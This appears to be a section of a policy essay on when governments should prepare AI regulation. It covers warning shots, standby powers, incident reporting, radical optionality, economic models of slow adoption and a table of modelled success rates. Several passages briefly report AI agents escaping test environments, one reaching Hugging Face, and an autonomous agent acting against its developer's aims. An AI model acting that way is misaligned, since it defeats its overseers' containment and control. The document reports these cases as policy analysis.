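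*Will there be warning shots?*, from August 2025, describes the reaction to early signs of danger as a collective shrug. That is no longer accurate, since legislators wrote several serious bills after incidents that did little damage. But the paper's central claim still holds, because nobody can learn how a superintelligent system would behave by watching agents copy health statistics.

*If Anyone Builds It* takes a related view, that disasters persuade only people who are ready to interpret them, and uses COVID-19 as the example. Experts had warned for years about leaks from laboratories that make viruses more dangerous. Then a pandemic that may or may not have begun with a leak killed millions of people, and governments still did not ban the research. By contrast, American officials who already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government used the attacks of September 11, 2001, as their opportunity,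 although Iraq had little to do with them.

Some campaigners conclude that persuasion has to come first, and that a warning will be useful roughly in proportion to the effort people have already put into explaining the danger. The history of American drug laws supports this. But Iraq is a troubling example, because earlier preparation determined a response that didn't fit the event.

Others are more hopeful that leaders will act without a disaster. They argue that politicians could wait when factories burned or mines exploded because their own lives were not at risk. An AI that could kill everyone would also threaten politicians' own lives, so once they believed in the danger, they would treat it like the threat of war. Supporters of this view point out that governments took nuclear weapons seriously early on.

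The nuclear example is weaker than it looks. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted disarmament, but they could not agree on terms. Leaders also have to believe in the danger before they will act to protect themselves, and many people may not believe in it until they see something go wrong.

In the model, the three views lead to different advice. If the worst systems give no warning, *w* is close to zero for the danger that matters. If warnings work only when people are ready to heed them, campaigners can raise *w* by preparing people. If leaders will act without a warning, governments can start building the regulator today, and the fraction drops out of the model.

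### Bills and powers held in reserve

The simplest preparation is to draft a bill before a warning comes. Drafting shortens *L*, and Congress already has three detailed bills on frontier AI. But legislators still have to pass a bill, and someone still has to hire and train staff.

A legislature can grant an agency a standby power in advance, which the agency can use without a further vote once a defined trigger is met, such as a test showing that a model can help design a biological weapon. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends "if-then" rules of this kind as one way to keep regulation flexible.

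LawAI (2026), the website of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, prints an unusual draft trigger by two writers who generally disagree about how much to regulate. Their example is a law against exporting models with certain risky capabilities. It would take effect one month after the commerce secretary found that an AI system existed that could:

- tell whether the law covered a given model, with error rates of no more than 1% in either direction
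- do so for every affected company at no more than $10,000 a model
- summarise its reasoning clearly enough for people to check

The clause is meant to allow a bargain in which people who want rules agree to wait until complying is cheap, and people who oppose rules today commit to accepting them later. Unlike a fixed starting date, the clause also adjusts to the pace of AI development.

The two writers admit that nothing in their draft forces the secretary to make the finding, so a government that disliked the law could never trigger it. Legislators could fix this by reversing the default, so that the law took effect on a set date unless the secretary certified that no such system existed.

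A deeper problem is that the trigger measures the cost of compliance instead of the danger. It relies on the guess that AI too weak to check compliance cheaply is also too weak to do great harm. A model could become very good at hacking before anyone had built the tool for checking compliance.

Standby powers also need staff. Canada's fertility agency had legal licensing powers for years but never had the detailed rules it needed to use them. By contrast, the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic took effect in hours, but there was no agreed test for when to use that power.

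### Catching smaller signs

Compulsory incident reporting could raise *w*, because officials would hear about failures that never make the news. How much it helps depends on what companies have to report. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and tests them on ten documented incidents. Five qualified for escalation, two for a lower-level alert and three for neither.

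This framework was designed to catch early signs, but it discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin and issued only an alert for the one loss-of-control case, in which an autonomous agent acted against its developer's aims. It worked best on sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear, and people would probably have noticed those anyway.

Existing laws are less useful for detecting patterns across incidents. California's SB 53 treats each incident separately, whereas EU rules require banks to add up computer failures that share a cause. The summer's escapes from test environments each did little harm, but the pattern mattered because several companies had the same kind of failure within months.

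Gomez and colleagues also want a short list of events that companies must report immediately, even if nobody has been hurt: a model helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and a developer losing control of a model. The precedent is the WHO's health regulations, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

Companies may not be frank about risks they only suspect. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) points out that developers often know the most about a technology but disagree with regulators about how far to take it, so they have little reason to report their beliefs honestly. Investigators can check reports of specific events, which makes those reports more useful than a company's own estimate of its risk.

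In August 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called voluntary reports insufficient and asked for compulsory ones, along with powers to investigate and information on how companies use their models internally. Arnold also wanted the government's ability to respond "in place before the next major incident", according to LawAI. In the model, that ability matters more than the reports, because a government with a 2.5-year lead time stays below the 43% ceiling no matter how well informed it is.

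### Radical optionality

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, both of the Institute for Law & AI, want governments to prepare as fast as possible while putting off most limits on what companies may build. They call this "radical optionality" because it keeps options open and because they would spend almost unlimited public money on it. Their case rests on four assumptions:

1. AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did within ten years.
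2. Nobody knows what form its benefits and dangers will take.
3. A technology with major military uses will need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions to provide that oversight takes years.

Their programme includes confidential reports to a federal agency, outside audits, whistleblower protections, government testing of models, and security standards to prevent the theft of model weights. They rank hiring above all of these and suggest a reserve corps of private experts the government could call up in an emergency.

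Winter and Bullock think the burden on companies would be tiny. They estimate that the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. They would also let a regulator, rather than a statute, define which models count as frontier AI. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but months later DeepSeek matched the best models after a final training run that reportedly cost less than $6 million.

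They leave out broader emergency powers because a president who could seize control of AI development in a real crisis could also use that power against political enemies. As an example, they cite the Pentagon, which in their view used powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic, an American company, over a contract dispute.

Two of their arguments are weaker. They say that a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted would still be worth its cost a thousand times over. Almost any measure would pass that test, so it doesn't help in choosing between measures that compete for the same few experts. They also rely on oversight by elected politicians to stop a stronger agency from looking for reasons to use its strength, but this works only if those politicians want restraint.

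A harder objection is that stricter rules may come too late. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticises a similar plan from the head of Anthropic, who wants transparency laws first and stricter rules once there is evidence to support them. Amodei also expects "powerful AI" within one or two years, and Transformer calls gradual lawmaking "dangerously naive" on that schedule. If the danger takes 18 months on average to arrive and nothing else in the model changes, a regulator with a lead time of 2.5 years is ready in time in only 8% of cases.

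Radical optionality does more than transparency laws because it also builds the agency. But without emergency powers or standby rules, its final step is still to pass a new law after a warning.

### The case for waiting

Governments that regulate early can get the technology wrong. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home audio taping that personal computers made largely obsolete almost at once. Winter and Bullock contrast this law with the government's hands-off approach to the early internet. Governments also have reason to wait because knowledge comes late, as Collingridge argued, and because laws are hard to repeal. Economists call the benefit of deciding later, with more information, option value. This benefit lasts only while the choice stays open, so waiting is worth much less if the harm cannot be undone.

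The strongest current version of the case is that AI will change a great deal, but that the change will take time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will determine how fast the effects follow. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years.

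They want serious reform of institutions and call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defence. They accept that slowing change can gain valuable time, but object to protecting the status quo for its own sake.

One of their projects would supply warnings directly by regularly testing whether AI can do open-ended AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. If later agents pass, governments would learn, without anyone being hurt, that AI might soon speed up its own development.

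In the model, this view implies a lower *d*. If the danger takes 15 years to arrive on average, even the slow regulator is ready in time in 75% of cases, and waiting does little harm.

That seems right for harms that spread as people adopt AI, such as job losses. It is less convincing for hacking, because OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a test environment without any customer adopting them. Resilience helps here in a way the formula leaves out, since repairing a computer system makes it safer whether or not a regulator exists, and without anyone having to guess when an attack will come.

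The disagreement about speed also matters less for policy than one might expect. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) was written jointly by this camp and the AI 2027 team, whose scenario describes extremely fast AI progress. Both sides supported transparency from developers, independent audits and a government able to track AI progress.

### When it pays to adopt more slowly

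Waiting can also mean delaying the use of a technology, which calls for early regulation. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents an economic model of when such a delay is worthwhile. In the model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that have switched will then be unable to go back.

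A sector should switch when its gain in output today exceeds the expected loss from being trapped:

α*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > μλη × [*Q*ₒ/(ρ − *g*ₒ) − (α − δ)*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ)]

*Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are their growth rates, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is how fast it would arrive if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket is the present value of everything the sector would lose, where δ measures the damage and ρ is the discount rate, which makes future losses count for less.

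Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. In the paper's example, the estimated probability that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the estimate falls to about 8%. More sectors should therefore switch to the technology as time passes, slowly at first and then faster. If half of the sectors that switch could not switch back, and damage ranged from one to five times a sector's output, full adoption should take about 40 years.

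The surprising result is that a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly if its potential damage is large. When its growth rate rises from 2.6% to 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Both the damage and the distant benefits grow with the technology's power, and larger distant benefits make a short delay matter less.

These figures are not a timetable for AI. The example assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so part of the delay is unrelated to danger. At the example's 4% discount rate, a permanent loss is worth 500 times its first-year size if it grows at 3.8% a year, but about 71 times if it grows at 2.6%. Small changes in the discount or growth rate would therefore change the answer a lot. If the damage is small compared with output, the result reverses and faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

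Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about a technology's risks as time passes, even if few sectors have adopted it. This assumption is also doubtful for AI, because several years without a disaster from today's models would be weak evidence that much stronger ones are safe.

Their more durable conclusion is that companies adopt the technology too fast when other people bear part of the damage. Taxes set for each sector would correct this, but setting them requires detailed knowledge of the damage. A simpler remedy is to let low-risk sectors adopt the technology freely and bar high-risk sectors from doing so until a set date. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (*Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) prefer testing a risky system in a restricted setting before deciding whether to release or withdraw it. The incidents of 2026 show that the restricted setting must also be able to contain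 the system.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning by using a technology as well as by waiting. People learn more by using it, but its use may be impossible to reverse. Waiting is safe but delays the benefits. They propose a cap on how far a company may scale up the technology in each period, which the regulator raises as reassuring evidence comes in. A company that learns something worrying can still go slower. They prove that such a cap gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the company knows or how much it cares about harm to others.

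A speed limit also gives institutions time to catch up, which means a lower *d* in the timing model. But if some warnings come from using AI, the limit will lower *w* as well.

### Comparing the proposals

The table applies the timing model to each proposal, using the same *w* and *d* as before and assuming that a regulator takes 2.5 years of work to build. "Preparation" means that two of those years come before the warning and six months after it. Doubling the number of warnings and halving the danger are arbitrary choices meant to show the direction and rough size of each effect.

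| Approach | Every warning persuades | Half of them persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing prepared | 26% | 19% |
| Reporting doubles the warnings | 33% | 26% |
| Preparation, starting today | 37% | 28% |
| Preparation, already finished | 51% | 36% |
| Standby power, agency started today | 38% | 38% |
| Standby power, agency already staffed | 60% | 60% |
| Full regulator started today, without a warning | 43% | 43% |
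| Speed limit halves the danger rate | 49% | 40% |
| Speed limit halves the danger and the warnings | 40% | 28% |

Standby powers do equally well in both columns because no one has to persuade a legislature once a defined trigger is met. This assumes that the trigger detects every warning and that the official in charge uses the power. Those are large assumptions, given that the institute's own draft left the decision to one secretary.

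Under radical optionality, the government starts preparing today but leaves the last step until after a warning. In the table, this is 6 points worse than building the full regulator now if every warning persuades, and 15 points worse if half do. In exchange, the government avoids imposing rules for a danger that may take another form or never come. Whether that looks like a fair trade depends on how much one trusts warnings.

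Nobody knows the right value of *d*. *Robust Technology Regulation* cites a survey in which experts' estimates of extreme risks from AI differed by a factor of about 100 between the 25th and 75th percentiles. But the case for preparing does not depend much on the exact value. Cutting the lead time from 2.5 years to six months adds about 11 points if the danger takes 15 years on average, 25 points if it takes three years, and 23 points if it takes 18 months.

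*If Anyone Builds It* argues that the most dangerous systems give no usable warning. If that is right, every approach that waits for a warning fails completely. A full regulator started today would still have its 43% chance. Slowing AI development would improve those odds, but governments couldn't enforce a legal limit on its pace until they had built an enforcer, which would take years. Until then, any slowdown would have to come from the companies themselves or from powers that governments already hold.
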